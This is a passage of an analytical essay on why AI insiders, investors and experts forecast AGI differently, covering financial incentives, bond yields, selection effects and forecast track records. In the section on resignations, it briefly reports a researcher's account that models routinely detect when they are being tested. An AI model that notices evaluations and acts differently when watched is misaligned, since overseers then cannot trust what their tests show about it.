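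Jack Clark gave a more specific forecast in September 2025, when he kept to early 2027 for "powerful AI". That is far earlier than the LEAP experts' median of 2050 for AGI, but the two dates aren't directly comparable. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, while Anthropic's covers only most disciplines, so a single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay LEAP's AGI by decades. Still, Murphy and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts, which cover many questions besides the date of AGI, fell far short of the leaders' warnings.

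Clark's stake was worth more than $20 billion fourteen months after he made the forecast. He already had a strong interest in Anthropic's success in 2025, but a precise date is an awkward way to promote the company, because anyone can check in 2027 whether he was right. A leader who only wanted to attract investors could say "soon" without ever being proven wrong. However, Anthropic sold its shares to the public before the forecast could be checked.

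Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made a forecast that is easier to compare with the panel's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* quotes him as expecting "ten-person, billion-dollar companies pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen predicted billion-dollar companies run by two or three people within about two and a half years, Altman replied that AI could do it sooner. LEAP asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

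Altman and the LEAP panel could both turn out to be right, even though he sounds years more optimistic, because the panel answered a much harder question. Altman's forecast was about a ten-person company worth $1 billion, or $100 million per employee. The panel's question required three five-person companies worth $10 billion each, or $2 billion per employee, which is twenty times as much.

An excited remark shortly before a funding round doesn't by itself show that a leader's forecasts follow his money. If a company raises money every six months, half of all days fall within the three months before a round, and so will about half of its leader's remarks, even if he never thinks about investors when he speaks. A study would have to collect everything a leader said about AGI over several years, including when the company wasn't raising money, and check whether his predicted dates for AGI moved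 earlier before funding rounds or share sales.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, two months before the company's shares began trading. The timing alone establishes little about his motives, because the call could be read as reassuring cautious investors or as putting the sale at risk.

### Leaders who say inconvenient things

People seldom invent statements that hurt themselves, so lawyers give such statements extra weight. Mark Zuckerberg made one about Meta in July 2026, when he told an internal meeting that over the previous four months AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had not "accelerated in the way" executives had hoped, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Replaced 10% of Staff With AI*. In May the company had laid off about a tenth of its staff and moved around 7,000 people into AI teams. It also planned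 to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, a sum that had already worried investors.

The simplest reading is that Zuckerberg meant it. The remark weakens the case for both the layoffs and the spending, and he made it to employees who could see how well the agents worked. But he also had reasons to say it whether or not he believed it. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* notes his admission that the company's bets on agents "haven't come to fruition yet". A chief executive who lowers expectations early gets less blame for poor results later, and the head of a company that size must know that what he tells staff may reach the press. He may also have wanted his staff to work faster.

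Either way, the remark shows that a leader can want a technology, spend heavily on it, and still notice that it is late. Wishful thinking may have shaped what he expected in the spring, but he changed his view after four months of disappointing results, which is quicker feedback than AGI forecasts usually get.

Amodei's warnings are harder to interpret. In a January 2026 essay, he repeatedly compared future AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and doubted that society was mature enough to handle it. Quartz wrote that the essay also read as a positioning statement for his company. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejected the familiar charge that Amodei was protecting his market position or using fear to slow competitors down, noting that he takes opposing arguments seriously and concedes where he might be wrong. But a skilled lobbyist would also write that way,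 so these qualities tell us little about Amodei's motives.

His call for a slowdown looks like stronger evidence, because a slower company earns its money later. How much it would cost him depends on who else slows down. Suppose a company expects to win 40% of a future market if it keeps pace with its rivals but only 10% if it falls a year behind, and that money a year later is worth about 9% less to it. The company loses only that 9% if every company waits a year, but about 77% if it waits alone, because its market share is a quarter as large and the money comes a year later. A call for everyone to slow down therefore costs a leading company little, and might benefit it if the rules were harder for newcomers to meet. Anthropic has also made promises about its own conduct, and according to Mint, it says it is working to put safety ahead of speed where they conflict. That promise would cost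 Anthropic far more than a general call for restraint, but only if the company kept it while its competitors raced ahead.

Treating Amodei's call for a slowdown as a statement against interest has a more basic problem. The call may conflict with his interest in building AI quickly, but it doesn't conflict with his interest in predicting that powerful AI is near. People call for a slowdown because they think powerful AI is near. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that politics moves too slowly for AI, and says that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An investor could read that same statement as a reason to buy shares. Of the two men, only Zuckerberg said something that would make a listener expect less from AI.

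Some of Anthropic's staff have been blunter than their chief executive. After Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply seems unlikely to have helped sell shares in a company that was about to go public. But candour is part of Anthropic's reputation, and Hubinger could say this without resigning. The same caution applies to letters from staff, such as *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Signatories who keep their jobs and shares have taken a risk, but they haven't yet lost money for their opinion.

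### What giving up shares reveals

Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon did more than make public statements. Kokotajlo was ready to forfeit his OpenAI equity in 2024, and Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, two months before his first shares were due to vest. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Coxon's sacrifice was real but limited. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares already. If Coxon thinks his warning could lead to a pause, he has put the value of his OpenAI shares at risk too. But hearing that OpenAI's technology is powerful enough to kill everyone may also make some people want to invest in it. Without knowing which effect he expected to be larger, we can't tell whether his shares gave him a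 financial reason to give the warning or to withhold it.

A little algebra shows what we can learn from an act like this. Let V be the value of the shares a person would receive by staying, and p the chance they give to a catastrophe that would make the money useless. Let C be how much they value leaving now, in the same units, which includes a clear conscience, the freedom to speak and any public attention. They leave if

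C > (1 − p)V.

Suppose an employee owns shares worth $1 million that a catastrophe would make worthless. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, she leaves if leaving is worth more than $500,000 to her. If she puts it at 5%, she leaves if leaving is worth more than $950,000. A person with a strong conscience and modest fears may therefore resign, while a more frightened colleague stays because she has children to support or thinks she can do more good from inside. (Leaving is probably also worth more to people who think catastrophe is likelier, since they feel worse about building something they think is deadly.) We can infer from a resignation that the person cared enough to give up the money, but not how likely they thought catastrophe was.

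It does make some explanations less likely, such as that Coxon wanted to raise Anthropic's share price. Kokotajlo's case also tells us something about timelines. OpenAI's shares should be worth a fortune if AGI arrives soon and people remain alive and free to enjoy it, so his early dates made the shares more attractive. Because he was prepared to give them up anyway, greed for the shares is a poor explanation of his dates.

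A person who gives up one stake can still have others. Kokotajlo's organisation will look more important if AI progresses fast, and Coxon's post brought him a lot of attention. These rewards could influence how each man reads new evidence, even if neither acted to get them.

A sincere forecast can still be wrong. Followers of failed doomsday prophets have given away their savings, which showed only that they believed the prophecy. To judge whether a forecast is likely to be accurate, we need to look at the evidence behind it. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what it might do under pressure to race. He had also seen models detect that they were being tested, which he called a daily fact of working with them. Outsiders can try to check his observations of the models. His prediction about how companies will behave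 under pressure is a judgment about people and institutions, and training AI models doesn't necessarily make someone good at that.

### What owning an AI share reveals

Investors who own AI shares have an obvious reason to talk enthusiastically about AI. If a survey found that people with more AI shares expected AGI sooner, the shares might have influenced their forecasts, but their forecasts could just as easily have led them to buy the shares. Someone who became convinced in 2022 that AI would change everything had good reason to buy Nvidia shares. That person would give the same survey answers today as someone who bought the shares on a friend's advice and became hopeful about AGI only after the price rose.

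Even if the survey had recorded when each person bought the shares, we would still need to know what they believed beforehand. Expectations can also change gradually as someone keeps buying, so that each purchase follows from a belief that earlier purchases encouraged. And many people own AI shares only because a pension fund bought shares across the whole stock market for them. We can't infer their opinions from these holdings, although owning the shares might still change what they think.

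A person may also buy AI shares because they *dread* AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes investors who buy them as insurance against a future in which AI takes away their income. An AI agent wrote all of the paper except its preface, but the mechanism is ordinary finance. Suppose an accountant thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy her career, and that an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to her if it did. Compared with a dollar she is certain to receive, a claim that pays one dollar only in that bad future is worth

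(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25.

She would pay 25 cents for it, even though she gives AI only a 10% chance of taking her job and hopes it won't. An observer who treated the price as a probability would wrongly conclude that she put the chance at 25% and wanted it to happen.

Share prices have further problems as a forecast of AGI. A company can make large profits from useful AI that never gets close to human ability. Fear of extinction should lower share prices while hope of rapid growth raises them, so the two could cancel out. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, add that even good news about growth could lower share prices, because faster growth should raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today.

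### What interest rates suggest

Chow and colleagues therefore look at interest rates instead. Their argument concerns transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If people expect to be far richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they also have less reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarce and the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, should rise. The basic formula is

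r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth. The term ρ covers impatience and the risk of death, and σ measures how much people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied a version of this formula that allows for uncertainty about when AI arrives. They assumed that if transformative AI arrived, there was a 15% chance that it wouldn't do what people wanted and everyone would die, and that otherwise growth would jump to 30% a year. With no chance of transformative AI, their model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8%. The table shows how much different forecasts would add to that rate.

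| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and real rates in the countries they studied had never gone above 5%. They concluded that investors clearly didn't expect transformative AI within ten years, and probably didn't expect it within thirty to fifty either.

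Interest rates could show when investors expect AI separately from how dangerous they think it will be, which share prices can't do. In the model, raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. An optimist and a pessimist who expect AI at the same time should therefore make almost the same bet against long-term bonds.

Investors also have a strong incentive to get the answer right. If interest rates should be three percentage points higher, correcting the mistake would cut the value of the $17 trillion of privately held US government bonds by about 12%, or $2 trillion, with about half the loss in long-term bonds. Anyone who foresaw this could profit by betting against the bonds, and Chow and colleagues encourage people who claim to expect AGI soon to do so. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has said publicly that he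 did.

That incentive is weaker than it looks, though, because the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. If a catastrophe comes suddenly, they may not change their minds in time, and an investor who is right about AI but ten years early could go broke waiting. Chow and colleagues accept both problems but reply that a person would need quite specific beliefs about sudden takeoff and slow markets to refuse the bet because of them.

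If the theory is right, interest rates are evidence that investors don't think AGI is almost here, but they can't show whether investors see a 10% chance of it or none. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add only half a percentage point to rates. During 2022 the 30-year real rate rose by two points, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' decisions. An effect of half a point would be impossible to pick out among changes that large. These figures also predate most of the recent growth in AI spending.

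### Objections to the theory

Critics mostly question whether expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker, who argues that growth brings better products as well as more of them. If a dollar in 2045 could buy a cure for ageing, people might save as much as they could until then, and interest rates would fall.

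Another objection is that if most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, ordinary workers may expect to become poorer and save more. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people's savings count for more in financial markets, so interest rates should mainly reflect what the winners want. They also argue that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting the whole economy.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has since built a model in which these answers fail. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that shares earn over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. The winners hold shares, while people who fear being left behind buy safe bonds and accept almost no interest in return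 for safety.

A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite result. In its model, a household's wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much automated labour the household will control, and the expectation of transformative AI pushes one-year interest rates up to between 10% and 16%. The later model also includes inequality but predicts rates near zero. Until economists agree on which model is closer to reality, a low interest rate could mean either that investors don't expect transformative AI or that they expect it and fear for their jobs.

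### How bonds react to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how interest rates change when news about AI arrives. They measured how yields on US government bonds (the interest rates implied by the bonds' prices) changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To check whether the changes were due to chance, they compared them with changes around randomly chosen dates in the same years.

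Long-term yields *fell*, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users predicted an earlier date for AGI. The result held when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three releases. On the simple theory, this would mean that progress in AI made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or limitless abundance. The average release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If the cuts had lasted, thirty of them would come to almost 1.5 points, most of the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assume for a world without transformative AI. It's hard to believe that AI releases made investors that pessimistic about growth.

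Other explanations seem more plausible. Yields would also fall if Maresca's frightened savers bought more bonds after each impressive release, or if rich shareholders saved most of their gains. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, likewise questions whether falling yields mean pessimism about growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe Kung's alternative, in which faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer to own. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, but they conclude that investors as a group take transformative AI seriously, since news about it moves the price of assets with no direct connection to AI companies.

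The type of model may matter as well. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) starts from the same puzzle and compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. Andrews and Farboodi report that the economist Dan Björkegren found that bond yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains widely and closed models to concentrate them among a few owners. Bond traders' responses to AI news would then depend on who they expect to profit from AI as well as when they expect it to arrive.

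## How much of the gap between groups could come from who chooses the job?

A survey of AI company staff reaches only people who wanted to work there, got the job and stayed. If people who already expect AGI early are keener to join, staff will give earlier dates than everyone else, even if the job never changes anyone's mind. A bond price, by contrast, reflects the views of everyone who trades the bond, including people who think AI is overrated.

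### How selection moves an average

AI Impacts treats a person's forecast as depending on what they know about AI and on other factors, such as their general optimism and their understanding of how technology has developed. Two people who know the same amount about AI can therefore expect different dates.

To see how large the effect could be, imagine a population of equally informed people whose forecasts of when AGI will arrive follow a bell curve, with an average of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years. Their willingness to work for an AI company also follows a bell curve. It depends on pay, location, friends and much else, but it has a correlation of 0.3 with expecting AGI earlier. The most willing tenth of them take jobs at AI companies.

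The average member of that tenth is 1.755 standard deviations more willing than the average person. (For any bell curve, this number is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of people above it.) With a correlation of 0.3, each standard deviation of willingness goes with a date that is 0.3 standard deviations earlier. So the people who join expect AGI earlier than the whole population by

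0.3 × 1.755 × 15 = 7.9 years.

The people who choose the job give an average date of 2042, though nobody in the example is wishful or better informed. The average for those who stay out is almost a year after 2050, so a survey comparing the two groups would find a gap of 8.8 years.

The people who join still disagree almost as much as the population does. Their forecasts have a standard deviation of 14.4 years, and about three in ten expect AGI after 2050. So the wide disagreement Karger and colleagues found among AI experts is not evidence against selection.

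This table shows how many years earlier than the whole population the joiners' average date would be under other assumptions.

| Share who join | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 7.9 | 13.2 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

The shift depends more on the correlation than on the share of people companies take. Cutting that share from 10% to 1% would increase the shift by about half, while tripling the correlation would triple it. The shift is also proportional to how much people disagree, so a standard deviation of 30 years would double every number in the table.

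Nobody knows how strong the correlation is. It has probably fallen as pay has risen, as in AI safety, because a company that pays millions also attracts people who would take the job whatever they thought about AGI. Managers who prefer to hire people with their own outlook push the correlation back up.

AI Impacts adds that selection doesn't bias an average that includes each group in proportion to its size. In the example, each joiner's forecast is 7.9 years too early, but nine times as many people are almost a year too late, so the errors cancel. The average becomes too early when joiners make more than their share of the forecasts. If they made half, the average date would be about 2046 instead of 2050. In practice they make many of them, since 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers.

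### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

The best-known evidence for selection comes from the public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed (the same data that failed to support the Maes–Garreau law). AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version with 65 of the original 95 predictions, leaving out duplicates, survey summaries and statements that weren't about general AI. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, about 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The last two groups had only six members each.

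Armstrong and Sotala had instead reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed with her. The spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, but it had one for how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". That entry appears 62 times, the same as the number of experts they said they had compared, and the remaining 33 predictions match their count of non-experts.

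"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons for their view and amateurs who relied on experts. Experts who did give reasons went into the other group, so Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appear on both sides of the comparison. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted as an expert. Both groups' dates cluster 16 to 25 years ahead, but because the groups were sorted this way, the similarity is no evidence that people who build AI forecast like people who don't.

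After Grace found the mistake, Armstrong sorted the predictions again, using AI Impacts' four groups.

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages appear to come from groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% is one prediction out of eight. The counts for the two kinds of researcher are 7 out of 13 and 6 out of 22, and chance would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. Armstrong himself called the data incredibly sparse.

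Selection alone could plausibly have produced the 18-year gap between the medians. Grace found that about 85% of AGI researchers expected AGI sooner than the median AI researcher did. If between a tenth and a third of AI researchers chose to work on AGI, the bell-curve model reproduces that figure when the correlation between expecting AGI early and choosing to work on it is roughly 0.5. That correlation is strong but believable, since people were choosing whether to spend a career on AGI when most of their colleagues thought it was far away.

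According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap grows from about five years among the earliest predicted dates in each group to at least sixty among the latest. Selection would produce this pattern if a minority of researchers expect AI to take a century or more and so avoid working on AGI. But the gap would also widen if every AGI researcher halved their estimate of the wait.

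### Is the gap an upper limit?

AI Impacts concludes that selection accounts for at most the full gap of roughly two decades. It reasons that wishful thinking and the planning fallacy would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier, and that few obvious causes would make them later. If these other causes explain part of the gap, selection explains only the rest.

This limit holds only if no other cause works in the opposite direction, and AI Impacts concedes that expertise could. People who try to build AGI may discover problems that outsiders haven't thought of. If this knowledge makes their forecast dates seven years later, selection and wishful thinking together must make them 25 years earlier to leave a gap of 18 years, so selection alone could exceed the limit.

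The sample is also too small to set a limit. The groups have 13 and 16 people, and the 18-year gap and the 85% figure imply a spread of about 17 years in each. The difference between the medians therefore has a standard error of about eight years, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 34 years. Interviews by Kruel in the same collection, which AI Impacts counts as partly a survey, give a larger gap of 31 years, with a median of 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers.

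Some of the gap may come from when people made their predictions rather than from disagreement. The predictions span at least twelve years, and AI Impacts didn't check whether AGI researchers had made theirs earlier. If AGI researchers typically made theirs in 2005 and the others in 2011, and everyone expected AI to take thirty more years, their median predicted dates would be six years apart.

AI Impacts also estimates that AI researchers' forecasts as a whole could be several decades too early, because the "others" gave such late dates. This is much weaker evidence. To measure selection, we would need to know what randomly chosen people would predict if they learned as much about AI as the researchers, and the forecasts of these six miscellaneous commentators don't show that. AI Impacts mentions a survey in which computer scientists and other academics had similar views, though it hadn't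 studied that survey in detail.

### Who answers, and who publishes

Researchers who study these groups then lose more people, because most of those they contact don't reply. The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded. The team tried to keep opinions about AI from affecting who took part by paying $50, sending several reminders and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

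The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. The 61% figure does not fit that description well, but unequal rates usually change the overall average only slightly. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, the largest difference the team found. If they made up 40% of the people contacted and responded at 84% of the average rate, they would make up about 34% of the sample. This six-point shortfall would make the average date only 0.7 years later.

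The check can't show whether respondents had different beliefs from nonrespondents with the same job, sex and citation count. The selection formula roughly estimates how much that could matter. Industry's response rate was about 9%, and academics' was about 15%. Suppose people who expect AGI early are slightly more willing to answer, with a correlation of 0.1, and dates have a standard deviation of 15 years. Industry respondents' dates would then average 2.7 years earlier than those of industry as a whole, and academic respondents' dates would average 2.3 years earlier than those of all academics. The gap between the groups would change by only 0.4 years. But if people in industry who expect AGI early were slightly less willing to answer, perhaps because they work on secret projects, and the pattern among academics stayed the same, the survey would make industry's dates look five years too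 late relative to academics'.

There is some evidence that enthusiasts and campaigners weren't heavily overrepresented in the survey. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive. But those who had thought more about its social effects gave a higher median chance of extinction (9%) than those who had thought little about them (5%). Thinking about the subject may have alarmed them, but alarmed people also have more reason to think about it. The same problem makes safety researchers' forecasts hard to interpret.

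Public predictions are selected differently, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to speak up, as the commenter on Armstrong's post observed. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that people like to say surprising things, and that people who collect predictions can accidentally leave out late dates. For example, Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. An early version of the collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's.

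AI Impacts gives an example in which ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it. The ten expected dates average 2050, but the dates that appear in the books average 2025.

The real effect seems much smaller. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and estimated that the statements put the median forecast less than a decade too early. This selection effect also doesn't explain why AGI researchers differ from other AI researchers, since the gap between them was larger in Kruel's interviews, where he asked the questions, than in the public statements. The two sources overlap, though, so this isn't an independent check.

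### Who leaves

Staff can also change a company's average forecast by resigning. Suppose 100 people at a company of 1,000 put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the other 900 put it at 5%. The average is 8.5%. If half of the worried group leave, the average among those who remain falls to 6.8%. If those 50 people then join a safety organisation of 100 people whose average was 20%, its average rises to 26.7%. The gap between the two workplaces has grown, without anyone changing their mind, from 11.5 percentage points to almost 20.

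The effect on timelines is harder to predict because people leave for opposite reasons. Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to advance fast, so when they left, the average forecast among their remaining colleagues became slightly later. Kokotajlo called for more transparency from the top AI companies when he left OpenAI, according to AI 2027, the scenario his group wrote. An engineer who decides that AGI is fifty years away may also leave, with much less publicity, and make the average earlier.

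Famous resignations are too rare to explain much of the gap by themselves. If one person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% leaves a company of 5,300 whose average is 10%, the average falls by about 0.015 percentage points. Job choice could explain a visible gap only if many worried people left quietly or chose not to apply.

### The toxicologists

The same question arises in the older field of toxicology, where many of the experts who judge whether chemicals are dangerous work for companies that make them. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared how experts and the public think about chemical risks. In a shorter account with the same title, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report that 170 members of the Society of Toxicology completed the questionnaire. Members who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than members in universities and government did,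 a difference the team called an "affiliation bias".

The clearest difference concerned animal tests. Toxicologists said whether they agreed with two statements. The first was that if a study finds a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The second, which didn't mention cancer, was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The team (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) later asked about both statements again in Canada, for *Intuitive Toxicology II*, and in Britain, for *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996). The table gives the percentages who agreed.

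| Employer | US: cancer finding applies to humans | Canada: animals predict humans in general | Canada: cancer finding applies | Britain: animals predict humans in general | Britain: cancer finding applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 22% | 68.2% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Universities | 48.9% | 71.7% | 58.3% | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Government | 52.7% | 68.4% | 56.4% | 50.0% | 35.2% |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least willing to accept that a cancer finding applied to humans. The difference from academics was much larger in the United States than in the later surveys in Canada and Britain, where it was only about one and a half standard errors. Neither of those two results would be convincing alone.

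Industry staff doubted animal tests mainly when the question mentioned a cancer finding. In Canada, mentioning one lowered their agreement by 26 percentage points, compared with 13 points among academics. In Britain, their agreement fell by 22 points, while academics' agreement rose slightly. This counts against the simplest selection explanation, that people who doubt animal tests go to work in industry, because such people should have doubted the tests in both questions.

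The doubts look like wishful thinking, since they appeared when the result was bad for the employer's products. But someone who already thought most chemicals were harmless might also accept animal tests in general, doubt a cancer finding, and be happier than most to work for a chemical company. Knowledge could also explain the doubts. In the British survey, 85.5% of all toxicologists agreed that animal studies overestimate cancer risks because some effects occur only at high doses. People in industry did more toxicological testing and may have seen more such cases.

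Other differences between the workplaces also complicate the comparison. Women made up 38.1% of the British academics but only 22.9% of the industry toxicologists, and women generally saw more risk in chemicals. If women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to accept a cancer finding, the different shares of women alone would account for three of the roughly ten points between British academics and industry.

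None of the three surveys separated the effects of selection from those of employment. They questioned people once, after they had taken their jobs, and didn't record their earlier views. Following people as they changed employers could have shown whether their views changed too. Slovic and colleagues said that separating the causes would take research designed to do so. A selection effect of ordinary size could account for the results. If a third of toxicologists work in industry, explaining the American gap through selection alone requires a correlation of a little over 0.4 between seeing chemicals as safe and being willing to work in industry. The Canadian gap requires about 0.25 and the British one about 0.15.

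Published AI researchers don't show the same split over danger. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Industry researchers gave slightly higher odds of good outcomes (a median of 30% for "on balance good", against 25% in academia) but the same odds of bad ones. This may be because AI companies attract people with opposite beliefs. Someone who thinks a chemical is poisonous seldom joins the company that makes it, but some people join AI companies because they think AI is dangerous and want to make it safer. If enough of them do, strong selection in both directions could leave the average risk forecast unchanged.

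## Do insiders expect more because they know more?

Company staff may expect more from AI than other people do because they know more about it. They use new models before the public does and see test results that their employers never publish. Unlike most of the other explanations, this one can be checked once the outcomes are known. If insiders know more, their forecasts should come true more often than outsiders' do.

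### The direction of the errors

Measure AI progress so that a higher number means more of it. Let I be the insiders' forecast, U the outsiders' forecast and Y what happened. Then

I − U = (I − Y) + (Y − U).

The gap between the groups is the amount by which insiders overshot plus the amount by which outsiders fell short. Suppose insiders expect AI to write 90% of a company's code by next year and outsiders expect 30%. If the answer is 80%, the outsiders' shortfall accounts for 50 of the 60 points, and better knowledge is a good explanation of the gap. If the answer is 35%, the insiders' overshoot accounts for 55 of them. One overshoot could be bad luck. If insiders keep overshooting, always towards the outcome they want, desire or strategic reporting becomes the better explanation. (A good record wouldn't show that insiders learned anything at work, since people who already understood AI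 may have been keener to join.)

If desire shapes forecasts, people who want faster progress should forecast too much of it, and people who want slower progress should forecast too little. The table sorts the best-documented cases on that basis.

| | Forecast more than happened | Forecast less than happened |
|---|---|---|
| Probably wanted faster progress | Dario Amodei on AI-written code; Elon Musk on AI smarter than any person; software developers on how much AI would speed up their work | LEAP's experts and superforecasters on hard coding problems |
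| Probably wanted slower progress | The writers of AI 2027 on most measures for 2025 | The 2022 tournament's experts on maths and exam tests; 421 mostly worried forecasters on AI revenue and hacking |

Nobody asked these forecasters what they wanted, so the rows are based on their public statements, their work or their opinions about AI's effects. The LEAP and tournament entries are the least reliable, because we know only that most LEAP panelists thought AI would be good for the United States and that the tournament's experts were more worried than its superforecasters.

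If stakeholders' forecasts depended entirely on what they wanted, only the top-left and bottom-right cells would have entries. All four do, so desire can't be the whole explanation, though it may still have influenced some of these forecasts.

### Tournament forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had answers, including four about AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

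| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more on every question. The experts feared AI more, so if a wish for slow progress had shaped the forecasts, theirs should have been lower than the superforecasters'. Better information explains the experts' higher forecasts more easily than wishful thinking does.

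The four results weren't independent, because language models improved quickly and raised all four together. If we count them as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is closer to a factor of 2.5, the ratio of the average probabilities (24.6% to 9.7%), than to the factor of about 65 we would get by multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent.

Experts may also just expect technology to move fast, as the tournament's climate questions suggest. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made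 them look better informed about AI but worse informed about climate.

The climate errors are also consistent with wishful thinking, since almost everyone would like cheap clean hydrogen. But forecasters with no preference would have made the same errors if they had taken companies' announced projects at face value.

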